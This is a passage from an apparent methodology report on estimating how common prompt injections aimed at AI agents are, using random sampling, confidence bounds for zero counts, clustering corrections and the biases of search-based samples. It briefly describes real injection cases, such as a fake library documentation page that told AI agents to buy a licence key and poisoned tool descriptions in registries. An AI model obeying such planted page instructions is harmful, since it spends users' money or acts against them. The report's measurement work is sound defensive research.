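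All of these faults are far more common than the attacks this report covers. The rarest that Zhang and colleagues counted in Common Crawl, an error in the rules for sharing data between sites, affected 69,546 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 285 of the same 24.8 million hosts.

### Expanding the sample in stages

Researchers who don't know how common a problem is can't tell in advance how large their sample should be. Zhang and colleagues propose starting small and letting the results determine when to stop:

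1. Shuffle the frame once and examine the first 2% of units as a pilot.
2. Double the sample to 4% by continuing down the shuffled list, and recalculate the share affected.
3. Stop if at least one unit is affected, the estimate has changed by no more than 5% of its value since the last stage, and the half-width of its 95% confidence interval is no more than 5% of the estimate.
4. Otherwise, double again to 8%, 16% and so on, up to the whole frame if necessary.

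For an estimate p from n of the N units, the half-width is

h = 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ]

The second fraction is the finite population correction, which shrinks the interval toward zero width as the sample approaches the whole frame. It has to be inside the square root. If it were outside, the procedure would stop earlier than it did in the tests Zhang and colleagues report.

The procedure needs both precision conditions because two successive estimates can agree by chance. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that checked only whether the estimate had changed. For the data-sharing error in the Tranco top 100,000, that version's estimate came within 5% of the true rate in fewer than half of the runs.

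They tested the full procedure 1,000 times on each of three faults in three populations. Each cell in the table gives the true rate, then the median sample size when the procedure stopped. Clickjacking is tricking a user into clicking something hidden.

| Population | Weak cookie settings | Weak clickjacking protection | Data-sharing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tranco top 100,000 | 23.3%; 8,000 | 11.0%; 16,000 | 0.76%; 100,000 |
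| Tranco top 500,000 | 23.3%; 20,000 | 9.7%; 20,000 | 0.58%; 320,000 |
| Common Crawl, 24.8 million | 31.3%; 990,000 | 18.5%; 990,000 | 0.28%; 990,000 |

In every cell, at least 98% of the runs ended within 5% of the true rate. For the common faults on Tranco, this required sampling between 4% and 16% of the list. For the data-sharing error in the top 100,000, every run ended up examining every domain. That was a lot of work but justified, because a fixed 2% sample would have come within 5% of the true rate only about one time in ten.

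Precision depends much more on the number of affected units in the sample than on the percentage of the frame sampled. When the condition is rare and the sample is a small part of the frame, the half-width is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, where x is the number of affected units found. A half-width of 5% of the estimate therefore takes about 1,500 affected units. A 4% sample of Common Crawl has about 2,800 hosts with the data-sharing error, which is why the procedure could stop so early. For the cookie fault, about 3,400 random hosts would have been precise enough. A 2% pilot was already about 500,000 hosts, so in a frame of this size it makes more sense to start with a fixed number of units.

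Injections are too rare for this procedure to save much work. Common Crawl has only 285 known affected hosts. After examining 64% of the frame, a survey of hosts would have found about 182 of them, and the half-width would still be about 9% of the estimate, even with the finite population correction. The survey would therefore have to examine the entire frame. With a looser tolerance of 10%, which Zhang and colleagues mention for smaller budgets, it could usually stop at 64%. A survey of pages would stop at 16% of the frame, or about 190 million pages, but that calculation wrongly assumes that affected pages are scattered independently.

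The procedure also never stops while the count is zero, because a sample with no affected units gives too little information about how common the problem is. This prevents researchers from declaring an attack absent after a small pilot, but if the attack really is absent, they will examine the whole frame. A survey with a limited budget therefore needs a maximum sample size, fixed in advance. If the count is still zero at that point, the result is an upper bound instead of an estimate.

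### Pages from the same host

Downloading 100 pages from one site is usually easier than downloading one page from each of 100 sites, so surveys often sample in two stages. They first draw clusters, such as hosts, and then draw pages within each. Visokay and colleagues drew 20,000 domains from each crawl and then a random sample of the pages on each domain. A page's inclusion probability is the product of the probabilities at the two stages. If a survey draws one domain in 1,000 and then 10 of its 50 pages, each sampled page has an inclusion probability of 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.02%, and a weight of 5,000, the inverse of that probability.

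Weights keep such an estimate unbiased, but they do not correct for how alike pages on the same host tend to be. Site operators, who can put the same text on every page, were responsible for 81% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. One host in their full dataset had 540 pages with the same instruction to treat the page as the authoritative source on its topic. Sampling more than a few of those pages adds little information to a survey.

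The design effect measures this loss. It is the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same number of units. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's work on surveys in 1965 and gives the usual approximation for clusters of equal size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

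Here m is the number of units sampled per cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between clusters. ρ is 0 if pages from one host are no more alike than pages from different hosts, and 1 if every host is wholly affected or wholly clean. Dividing the total number of sampled units by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent units that would give the same precision.

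Suppose the consumer group examines 100 pages on each of 300 hosts and finds all 30,000 clean. If every host is wholly affected or wholly clean, the first page shows which it is, and the other 99 add no information. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 1 = 100, so the 30,000 pages are equivalent to only 300 independent pages. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1%, compared with 0.01% for 30,000 independent pages.

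The table compares this design with one that spreads the same 30,000 pages over ten times as many hosts.

| Intraclass correlation | Effective size, 300 hosts × 100 pages | Effective size, 3,000 hosts × 10 pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | about 15,100 | about 27,500 |
| 0.1 | about 2,750 | about 15,800 |
| 1 | 300 | 3,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between pages on the same host halves the effective sample size when the group takes 100 pages per host. Visokay and colleagues limited this problem by taking few pages from many domains. Their average crawl had 72,000 pages from about 20,000 domains, or 3.6 pages per domain, so the design effect could not exceed 3.6 if each domain had supplied the same number of pages. They list as a limitation that their statistical model does not account for the similarity between pages of one domain, because this would have required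 too much computation.

Clustering can greatly reduce a survey's chance of finding an injection, as the rates from Common Crawl show. If the group drew 30,000 pages independently from the 1.2 billion that Khodayari and colleagues searched, it would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one affected page. If it instead drew 300 hosts at random and took 100 pages from each, its chance would be at most about 0.3%, because so few hosts are affected.

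The correlation ρ in the formula has to be the correlation for the attack itself. Pages on one host may share a language and a layout while only one of them contains an injection. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of clustered data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a question about the median and about 621 for a question about the 95th percentile. A value of ρ from a survey of another property of web pages may therefore be badly wrong for an attack.

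When a sample contains enough affected units, researchers can estimate the effect of clustering from the data. Yan had a security practitioner read 50 complete files to measure what share of their security rules an extraction program had found. To get a confidence interval, Yan redrew whole files at random from that set 10,000 times, keeping the rules from each file together, and recalculated the share each time. This method fails when a survey finds no affected units, because every redrawn sample also has none and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, however few hosts the survey covered.

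A sample with no affected pages contains no information about ρ either, so the group has to assume a value based on how the attack spreads. Visitors who post reviews act mostly independently, so a low value is reasonable unless one person posts the same text on many pages. For text that a site's operator could have added everywhere at once, the cautious choice is to assume ρ is 1 and calculate the upper bound from the number of hosts.

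## Setting the sample size and calculating what a zero excludes

If the consumer group examines all 3,000 of its random pages and finds no attack, it can calculate how common the attack would have to be for that result to be unlikely. Assume throughout that the pages are independent random draws (in a clustered sample, the effective sample size replaces n) and that the detector makes no mistakes.

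### The rule of three

If a share p of all pages carries the attack, one random page is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random pages are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. With n = 3,000, that probability falls quickly as p rises.

| True prevalence | Chance that 3,000 pages include no case |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% |
| 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% |

If one page in 500 carries the attack, an empty sample would be a freak result. The 95% upper bound is the prevalence at which the chance of an empty sample has fallen to 5%:

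(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 pages, this comes to 0.0998%. The bound is about 3/n when p is small. This is because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3.

Doctors used this rule long before anyone surveyed web pages for attacks. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explained it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), crediting Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Louis had also covered intervals after zero successes in a 1981 note. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The highest bounds came from surgeons reporting on fewer patients, which does not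 mean those operations were more dangerous.

For other confidence levels, the 3 changes to 2.3 (90%) or 4.6 (99%). The table gives exact bounds.

| Units examined, all clean | 90% bound | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.28% | 2.95% | 4.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.230% | 0.299% | 0.459% |
| 10,000 | 0.023% | 0.030% | 0.046% |
| 100,000 | 0.0023% | 0.0030% | 0.0046% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00023% | 0.00030% | 0.00046% |

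Checking ten times as many units and still finding no attacks lowers the upper bound on prevalence to a tenth. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% at the same bound takes about 54% more units. The rule of three is already a good approximation at n = 100. Even for 20 patients, Eypasch and colleagues get 15% from the rule, compared with 14% from the exact calculation.

### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability

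As with any confidence interval, this bound doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that prevalence is below 0.1%. The 5% in the derivation is the chance of getting an empty sample if prevalence is 0.1%. The probability that prevalence is at least 0.1%, given an empty sample, can be very different.

Suppose 1,000 teams each survey a different archive by sampling 3,000 random pages. In 900 of the archives, the prevalence of attacks is 0.1%, just above the upper bound that an empty sample would give. The other 100 have no attacks. About 45 of the 900 teams find nothing by chance, as do all 100 teams with clean archives, so 31% of the 145 empty samples come from archives whose prevalence is above the bound. If instead only 100 archives have attacks at that prevalence and 900 are clean, about 5 of the 905 empty samples, or 0.6%, come from affected archives. An empty sample gives the same bound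 in both cases, but the bound is more than 50 times as likely to be wrong in the first.

Even in the first case, about 955 of the 1,000 teams publish a correct bound, because most teams with affected archives find at least one case and report a higher bound. But among the teams that find no cases, the share with a correct bound may be quite different.

The bound also does not predict what another survey will find. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* about testing AI-text detectors on human-written documents, where one test with no false alarms does not mean the next will also have none. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) warn against the related mistake of treating 3 as an upper limit on the number of cases in a future sample. If prevalence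 were exactly 0.1%, a second sample of 3,000 pages would contain more than three cases about 35% of the time.

### Five bounds from the same zero

The interval in most introductory textbooks, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless when a survey finds no cases. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for emergency physicians, points out that such approximate methods cannot handle a count of zero. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) describes simulations in which a program draws 30 observations and then stops as soon as an interval of this kind is narrow enough. An event with a probability of 0.1% is missing from the first 30 draws 97% of the time, and the program then calculates an interval of zero width and stops.

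Other methods do give a usable answer, but not the same one.

| Method, at the 95% level | Upper limit with no cases | Result for 0 of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided exact | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 0.100% |
| Two-sided exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 1 − 0.025^(1/n) | 0.123% |
| Two-sided Wilson | 3.84/(n + 3.84) | 0.128% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)) | 0.100% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | about 1.92/n | 0.064% |

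The two exact methods allocate the permitted 5% error rate differently. A one-sided upper bound can be wrong only by being too low, so the method allows the full 5% for that error. A two-sided interval can also be wrong by starting too high, and Clopper and Pearson's method allows 2.5% for each error. When the count is zero, the interval starts at 0% and can't start too high, so its upper limit is a 97.5% bound.

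The Wilson interval includes every prevalence that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. It calculates the standard error from the candidate prevalence instead of the sample, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when the sample contains no cases. O'Neill (2021), in *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval*, derives the expression in the table and notes its resemblance to the rule of three. But the method relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when the expected number of cases is around three. A one-sided Wilson bound at 95% would be 0.090%. If prevalence were 0.095%, 5.8% of samples would contain no cases, and the bound would be too low in all of them.

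The Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible prevalences before the survey. The uniform prior treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, the probability that prevalence exceeds b after n clean units is (1 − b)^(n + 1). This is nearly the same as in the exact calculation, so the bounds are almost equal. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0% and 100%. A sample with no attacks removes almost all the weight near 100%, leaving most of it close to zero.

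Statisticians disagree about which method is best. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples and the Agresti-Coull interval for larger ones. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) acknowledges that many methodologists consider exact intervals too wide. However, the coverage of exact intervals never drops below the stated level. This guarantee is worth some extra width when claiming that an attack is rare, because the error to avoid is a bound that is too low. At a true prevalence of 0.07%, about 12% of samples of 3,000 would contain no attacks, and the Jeffreys bound of 0.064% would be too low in all of them. The one-sided exact bound is therefore a sensible default for a zero result. According to Tuyl and colleagues, it is also the only popular non-Bayesian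 method that leads to the rule of three.

The group should choose its method before it sees the count. If it planned to publish a one-sided bound after finding nothing and a two-sided interval otherwise, its published result would exclude a true prevalence of 0.1% in about 6% of surveys, instead of the intended 5%. The group also has to name the method when it publishes the result. Otherwise, a reader who compares 0.128% from one survey with 0.064% from another might think the attack had become half as common, when both teams had found no attacks in 3,000 pages.

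### Using what was known before

The uniform and Jeffreys priors both assign equal probability to a prevalence above 50% and a prevalence below it. Hardly anyone planning a survey of a rare attack believes this, which is one reason *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends a prior that uses what people know.

Bayesian analysts usually express the prior for prevalence as a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen a + b units, of which a were cases. Its mean is a/(a + b). After a survey of n clean units, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1) and the Jeffreys prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5).

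Winkler and colleagues' main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on medical scans. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. They assumed the same average risk for the new agent and a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both assumptions. Updating it with the 167 patients' results gives a 95% upper bound of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

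This prior is supposedly worth only 28 patients, but it has a large effect because of its shape. A beta distribution whose parameter a is as small as 0.042 has most of its probability extremely close to zero, and this one gives about a 66% chance that the risk is below one in a million. A doctor might agree with both of the original assumptions and still reject that figure. Winkler and colleagues also tried priors of other strengths with the same mean, and the bound varied a good deal but stayed below 0.4%. Anyone who uses an informative prior should look at the whole distribution, not only at the two numbers used to fit it.

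The consumer group could base its prior on earlier crawls or on experience with similar attacks. The next table shows three priors and the result each gives after 3,000 clean pages.

| Prior | Mean before the survey | 95% bound before | 95% bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 95% | 0.100% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.299% | 0.075% |
| Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.01% | 0.030% | 0.023% |

The bound in the last row comes mostly from the prior. The survey lowered the bound by less than a quarter, and the group would have needed about 13,000 clean pages to reach 0.023% with the exact method. The prior could also be badly out of date if an attacker started a campaign after the earlier crawls.

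Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, goes further than Winkler and colleagues and finds no acceptable treatment of zero counts outside Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian bound gives the probability that the attack is rarer than some figure, which is usually what people want to know. But with no cases in the data, that probability depends heavily on the prior, which readers may not share. It is safer to publish the exact bound, along with the count and sample size so that readers can calculate a Bayesian bound with their own prior.

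Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious bound can stop being cautious when used in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the upper bound on the false-positive rate, 3/13,000, gave her only about a 2% chance of having the disorder. The researchers' best estimate of the rate gave about 5%, so the bound had understated her risk. Similarly, if AI agents make a million visits to shop pages chosen at random, multiplying by the group's bound of 1 in 1,000 gives 1,000 visits to affected pages, which is an upper limit on the expected number rather than a forecast.

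### Choosing a sample size

To plan a survey, the group turns the formula round. It decides what prevalence would matter and calculates how many pages it needs to exclude it:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or about 3/p

For a prevalence of 0.1%, the shortcut gives a sample size of 3,000 and the exact formula gives 2,995, which Mandap and colleagues also give for their tests. The same n gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case if prevalence is exactly p.

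Khodayari and colleagues found about 11.5 affected hosts per million in Common Crawl. At that rate, a survey would need about 261,000 random hosts for a 95% chance of including at least one affected host, and about 60,000 for an even chance. A sample of 10,000 hosts would find nothing about 89% of the time. A zero from that sample would not show that injections had disappeared, since it would be the most likely result even if the rate had not changed.

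A sample just large enough to exclude a given prevalence if it contains no cases will often contain at least one, even when the true prevalence is lower. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) examines a rule under which an event is declared rarer than 1% after 299 draws without a case. When the true rate was 0.5%, this happened only about 22% of the time. For an 80% chance that all 2,995 pages are clean, the prevalence has to be no more than about one in 13,000, a thirteenth of the 0.1% that the group wants to exclude.

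Many surveys look for several kinds of attack at once. If the group searches for ten kinds and finds none, it can treat them as one broad attack, and the bound of 3/n applies to their combined rate. If some kinds turn up and the group wants to set limits on the others, each limit adds another chance of being wrong. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes a simple correction that replaces the 3 with ln(M/0.05) for M kinds. With ten kinds this is 5.3, which raises the bound for each missing kind from 0.1% to 0.18% in a sample of 3,000. The paper calls this correction conservative because it allows for all ten kinds being missing.

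### One, two or three cases

The exact method extends to small counts. Instead of the prevalence at which an empty sample has a 5% chance, the group looks for the one at which x or fewer cases have a 5% chance. For one case, the equation is

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

If a sample of n contains x attacks, a spreadsheet can calculate the upper bound as the 95% point of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution. For rare attacks, the bound is approximately a constant divided by n.

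| Cases in 3,000 pages | Estimate | One-sided 95% upper bound | Constant | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.100% | 3.00 | 0% to 0.123% |
| 1 | 0.033% | 0.158% | 4.74 | 0.0008% to 0.186% |
| 2 | 0.067% | 0.210% | 6.30 | 0.008% to 0.241% |
| 3 | 0.100% | 0.258% | 7.75 | 0.021% to 0.292% |

If a survey finds only one case, the true prevalence could plausibly be more than five times the estimate or less than a fortieth of it. The survey shows that the attack exists in the archive but gives only a rough idea of how common it is.

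The group can also use these constants to plan a survey that allows for a few cases. To conclude that prevalence is below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 pages with no cases, about 4,740 with one, 6,290 with two or 7,750 with three. If the true prevalence is 0.02%, a survey of 2,995 pages that allows no cases has about a 55% chance of supporting that conclusion, while a survey of 7,750 pages that allows up to three has about a 93% chance.

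The group has to fix the plan in advance. If it examined 2,995 pages, found one case and only then decided to continue to 4,740, it would have a second chance to claim that prevalence is below 0.1%. If the true prevalence were 0.1%, it would wrongly make that claim about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Mandap and colleagues also require a sample size fixed beforehand, and say that stopping in response to the results calls for a sequential method, which is designed for repeated looks at the data.

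### Estimating a rate instead of excluding one

Finding a case is much easier than measuring how common cases are. Suppose the group wants the half-width of its 95% interval to be a fraction r of the prevalence. It then needs approximately

n = 3.84 × (1 − p)/(p × r²)

For a rare attack, precision again depends on the number of cases, and the group needs about 3.84/r² of them.

| Half-width relative to the rate | Cases needed | Units at a rate of 0.1% | Units at 11.5 per million |
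|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 15,000 | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 61 | 61,000 | 5.3 million |
| 10% | 384 | 384,000 | 33 million |

The formula is only approximate for small counts. With 15 cases, the exact interval runs from 44% below the estimate to 65% above it. The sample sizes also depend on the prevalence, which the group doesn't yet know, so it should plan with the lowest prevalence it wants to measure. The last sample size in the table is larger than the 24.8 million hosts that Khodayari and colleagues examined, but for a population of that size the finite population correction reduces it to about 14 million.

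Some sample-size calculators require an absolute precision instead, such as plus or minus one percentage point. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the usual formula then gives a sample of only 38 units, as *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* illustrates. The arithmetic is correct, but the survey would be useless because a sample of 38 would contain no cases about 96% of the time, and the permitted error is ten times the prevalence being measured.

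### When the population is small

The formulas so far treat the population as unlimited. In a real frame, every page that the group examines leaves one fewer that could be hiding an attack. If D of the N units carry the attack and the group draws n without repetition, the chance of missing them all is

C(N − D, n)/C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of different ways to choose n units from N. This is the hypergeometric formula. For a single affected unit it reduces to 1 − n/N, the share of the population that the group leaves unexamined. Lowering that chance to 5% therefore means examining 95% of the population.

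For a registry of 20,000 servers, the requirements are as follows.

| To exclude this many affected servers or more | Servers to examine, all clean | Share of the registry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,000 | 95% |
| 2 | 15,528 | 78% |
| 3 | 12,632 | 63% |
| 10 | about 5,180 | 26% |
| 100 | about 590 | 3% |

The shares would be almost the same for a registry of two million. If a random sample of half of any large registry is clean, at most four servers in the whole registry carry the attack, at 95% confidence. If five did, the sample would miss all of them only about 3% of the time. Random sampling can show that poisoned servers are rare, but showing that a registry contains none takes almost as much work as checking every server.

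The finite-population correction hardly matters when the sample is a small part of the frame. If 3,000 pages sampled from an archive of 400,000 are all clean, the hypergeometric formula limits the number of affected pages to 397, compared with 399 from the binomial formula. The correction matters more when half of a 20,000-server registry is sampled. The upper limit is then four servers, or 0.02%, whereas the rule of three would give 0.03%.

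O'Neill adapts the Wilson interval to finite populations by replacing the sample size n with n × (N − 1)/(N − n), where N is the population size. This value grows without limit as the sample approaches the whole population. For a zero result from half of the 20,000 servers, his formula gives an upper limit of 3.84 affected servers, which excludes four. But a random half would miss all four about 6% of the time, so the hypergeometric calculation is safer with numbers this small.

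If a perfect detector finds nothing in a complete census, prevalence is zero on that date. O'Neill distinguishes this share of an actual population from the rate of the process that produced it. A platform that wants to know how likely the next uploaded server is to be poisoned has to treat even a complete registry as a sample of that process. If all 20,000 servers in a registry are clean, the 95% upper bound on that chance is 0.015%, provided future uploads come from the same mix of people as past ones.

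## Sampling from search results and top lists

The formulas for a zero result assume random draws, but researchers sometimes examine the first results of a search instead. Suppose the consumer group has no web archive to draw from. It types queries such as "buy running shoes" into a search engine, opens the first results and continues with new queries until it has 3,000 different shop pages. None of them carries the attack, but the group can't use the rule of three to set an upper bound of 0.1%, because it doesn't know how likely an affected page was to appear among its 3,000.

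Search is still attractive because it requires no list of the population and can find pages that went online after the last archive crawl. On GitHub, it lets researchers look through the code of many projects without downloading them. A search box may be the only way to see what a registry of AI tools contains. Researchers can also search for an attack's own wording and find examples in minutes that a random sample would probably miss. These examples help researchers study how an attack works, but they don't show how common it is.

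### How a search selects units

GitHub documents its search limits in unusual detail. Its *REST API endpoints for search* covers searches that programs send, and a separate help page covers code searches on the website. The table gives the limits as of mid-2026. A repository holds the files of one project, and its default branch is usually the main version of the code.

| | Search by a program | Search on the website |
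|---|---|---|
| Results per search | At most 1,000 | At most 100 |
| Order of results | "Best match", based on several factors that GitHub does not list | No choice of order |
| Repositories searched | Up to 4,000 that match the query's filters | Indexed ones only, which may leave out very large ones |
| Largest file | Under 384 KB | 350 KiB |
| Versions searched | Default branch only | Default branch only |

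If 20,000 files match a query, a program receives at most 1,000 of them (5%), selected by an unknown rule. A slow search may return even fewer, because GitHub stops it at a time limit and returns only the matches found so far. Programs can send only 9 or 10 code searches a minute (the documentation gives both figures).

GitHub's website search cuts off every line after 1,024 characters and leaves out generated code, so it will miss a poisoned tool description that a build program has packed into one very long line. GitHub also warns that "Exhaustive search is not supported."

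Duplicates can make a count too high or too low. GitHub indexes forks, which are users' own copies of a repository, like any other repository, so one poisoned file in a repository with 200 forks could fill a whole page of results. But in searches by file path, GitHub shows only a few of the files with similar content unless the user asks for the rest. Researchers have to remove duplicates themselves, according to the unit of counting they defined beforehand.

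Two people can also get different results from the same query. A GitHub search includes private repositories that the user can read, so the results depend on the account. Web search results may depend on the user's location and language, and they change from day to day. Researchers who rely on search should save the results, because it may be impossible to retrieve the same list again.

The choice of query has the largest effect. For example, Khodayari and colleagues searched Censys and Shodan for known injection phrases, so their matches can't give a rate. If such a search finds nothing, it shows only that the searchable part of the index contains none of the listed phrases. The search would miss an attacker who used other words or put the text where the search engine doesn't look.

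### The relative chance of inclusion

These effects combine into one ratio, r, which is the chance that an affected page enters the sample divided by the chance that an unaffected page does. Suppose affected shop pages are 80% as likely as unaffected ones to be in the search engine's index. If indexed, they are half as likely to match the group's queries, and if they match, they are a quarter as likely to rank among the first results. Then r is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1, so an affected page is a tenth as likely to enter the sample as an unaffected one.

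If the prevalence in the population is p, the expected share of affected pages in the sample is

r × p/(r × p + 1 − p), or about r × p when the attack is rare

If prevalence is 0.1% and r is 0.1, only about 0.01% of the results carry the attack. A sample of 3,000 results then contains 0.3 affected pages on average instead of 3, and about 74% of such samples contain none.

A zero in n results therefore puts a bound of about 3/n on r × p. The bound on prevalence itself is

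p < 3/(n × r)

| r | Upper bound after 3,000 results with no case |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | about 1% |
| 0.01 | about 9% |
| 0 or unknown | none from this formula |

For an r of 0.01, the short formula gives 10%, which is slightly too high because the formula relies on the attack being rare. The group could also solve the formula for r to see what it would have to assume. To claim that prevalence is below 0.5%, it would need to argue that r is at least 0.2.

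This calculation requires some part of the process to be random. If a search engine gave everybody the same list, the selection of pages would not be random, and the probabilities would have to describe where attackers put their text. An r of 0.1 would then mean that a page in the group's results is about a tenth as likely to carry the attack as a page in the whole population. The calculation also treats pages as independent, which is wrong if one attacker controls hundreds of them.

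Without any assumption about r, the group knows only about the pages that it examined. If it found no attack on n of the N pages in the population, the prevalence could be anything up to

(N − n)/N

because every page outside the sample could be affected. Suppose the country has 400,000 shop pages. The 3,000 clean results then leave open any prevalence up to 99.25%. Nobody would believe that 397,000 shop pages carry hidden instructions, but the reason for disbelieving it has to come from somewhere other than the search. A random sample of the same size with no cases would limit the number to 397 at 95% confidence.

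Positive finds are more informative. If 2 of the 3,000 results carry the attack, at least 2 of the country's 400,000 pages do, whatever r is, and the upper limit becomes 397,002. A search can therefore prove that an attack exists and give a minimum count, provided the detector is right about the pages it flags.

### Whether r is above or below 1

Attackers who want victims have a reason to make their pages easy to find. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes two campaigns that used search manipulation. In one, a fake documentation site for a Python library told AI agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The attacker filled the page's code with keywords about installing software, and Zscaler shows the site at the top of the search results. In the other, a site imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and used keywords such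 as "DeBank Login" to attract search traffic.

For searches like these, r may be far above 1. But Zscaler, a security company, reports individual cases without saying how many pages it examined, so r can't be calculated from its findings. The Python library was also fake, and a site can probably reach the top more easily for a name its owner made up than for "running shoes". A page's chance of appearing can range from almost zero to very high, depending on the query.

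An older form of attack shows how far search results can differ from the web as a whole. Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2011), in *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, collected the results of 218 drug-related queries every day for nine months. About a third of the results led to one of more than 7,000 infected hosts. The attackers had broken into high-ranking websites to send people who searched for medicines to unlicensed pharmacies. Because the attacks targeted these searches, the one-third share can't be used as an estimate of how many websites were infected overall.

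Other evidence suggests that r is below 1. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems rarely retrieve an injection in response to natural queries unless its author has optimised it for retrieval. The paper studies systems that retrieve text from outside collections, which may rank text differently from a web search engine. The same reasoning applies to web search, though, because an instruction that a site owner put in a page's code to annoy AI crawlers does not help the page rank for a search such as "running shoes".

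Popularity could also lower r, because the 10,000 most popular domains have lower injection rates than others. Khodayari and colleagues found that the rates rose sharply beyond rank 100,000 and that affected domains were concentrated between ranks 100,000 and one million. If a search engine ranks popular sites higher, its first results will come disproportionately from the sites where injections are rarest. A list of the top 10,000 sites excludes all lower-ranked sites. Such a list can overstate or understate prevalence, as Zhang and colleagues found for ordinary security faults.

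Job listings, web hosting, phone services and shopping were exceptions to the popularity pattern, with higher rates even on some highly ranked domains. The consumer group studies shops, so popularity is a poor guide to whether its estimate will be too high or too low, let alone by how much.

### Why a large search sample can mislead

Collecting more results doesn't move r toward 1, so a larger sample narrows the interval around an estimate that is still biased. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, r is 0.1, and the group collects 300,000 results from a very large population. It can expect about 30 affected pages. With exactly 30, its estimate is 0.01%, a tenth of the true prevalence. An interval calculated as if the sample were random runs from about 0.007% to 0.014%, which excludes the true value.

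Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox and gives an exact formula for the error of any sample, random or not:

sample share − population share = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, n/N. The standard deviation σ measures how much units differ, and for a yes-or-no condition it is √[p(1 − p)]. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between being affected and being in the sample. (The design effect uses the same symbol for the intraclass correlation, which is a different quantity.) Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N, but nothing keeps it there when the sample comes from a search.

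Even a correlation that most researchers would call negligible can keep every case of a rare attack out of the sample. Suppose 1% of the 400,000 shop pages, or 4,000 pages, carry the attack and none of them appears among the group's 3,000 results. The formula then gives a ρ of about −0.009. In a random sample from a population of this size, ρ would typically be around 0.0016 in either direction.

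Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. A large survey asked people who chose to respond how they would vote, and their willingness to report a vote for Donald Trump had a correlation of about −0.005 with actually supporting him. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same framework to a poll from the 2024 election and again finds larger errors in states with larger samples.

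These polls could be checked against an election result. A survey of hidden instructions has no such check, so the group can calculate what ρ would have to be for a given prevalence but can't measure ρ itself.

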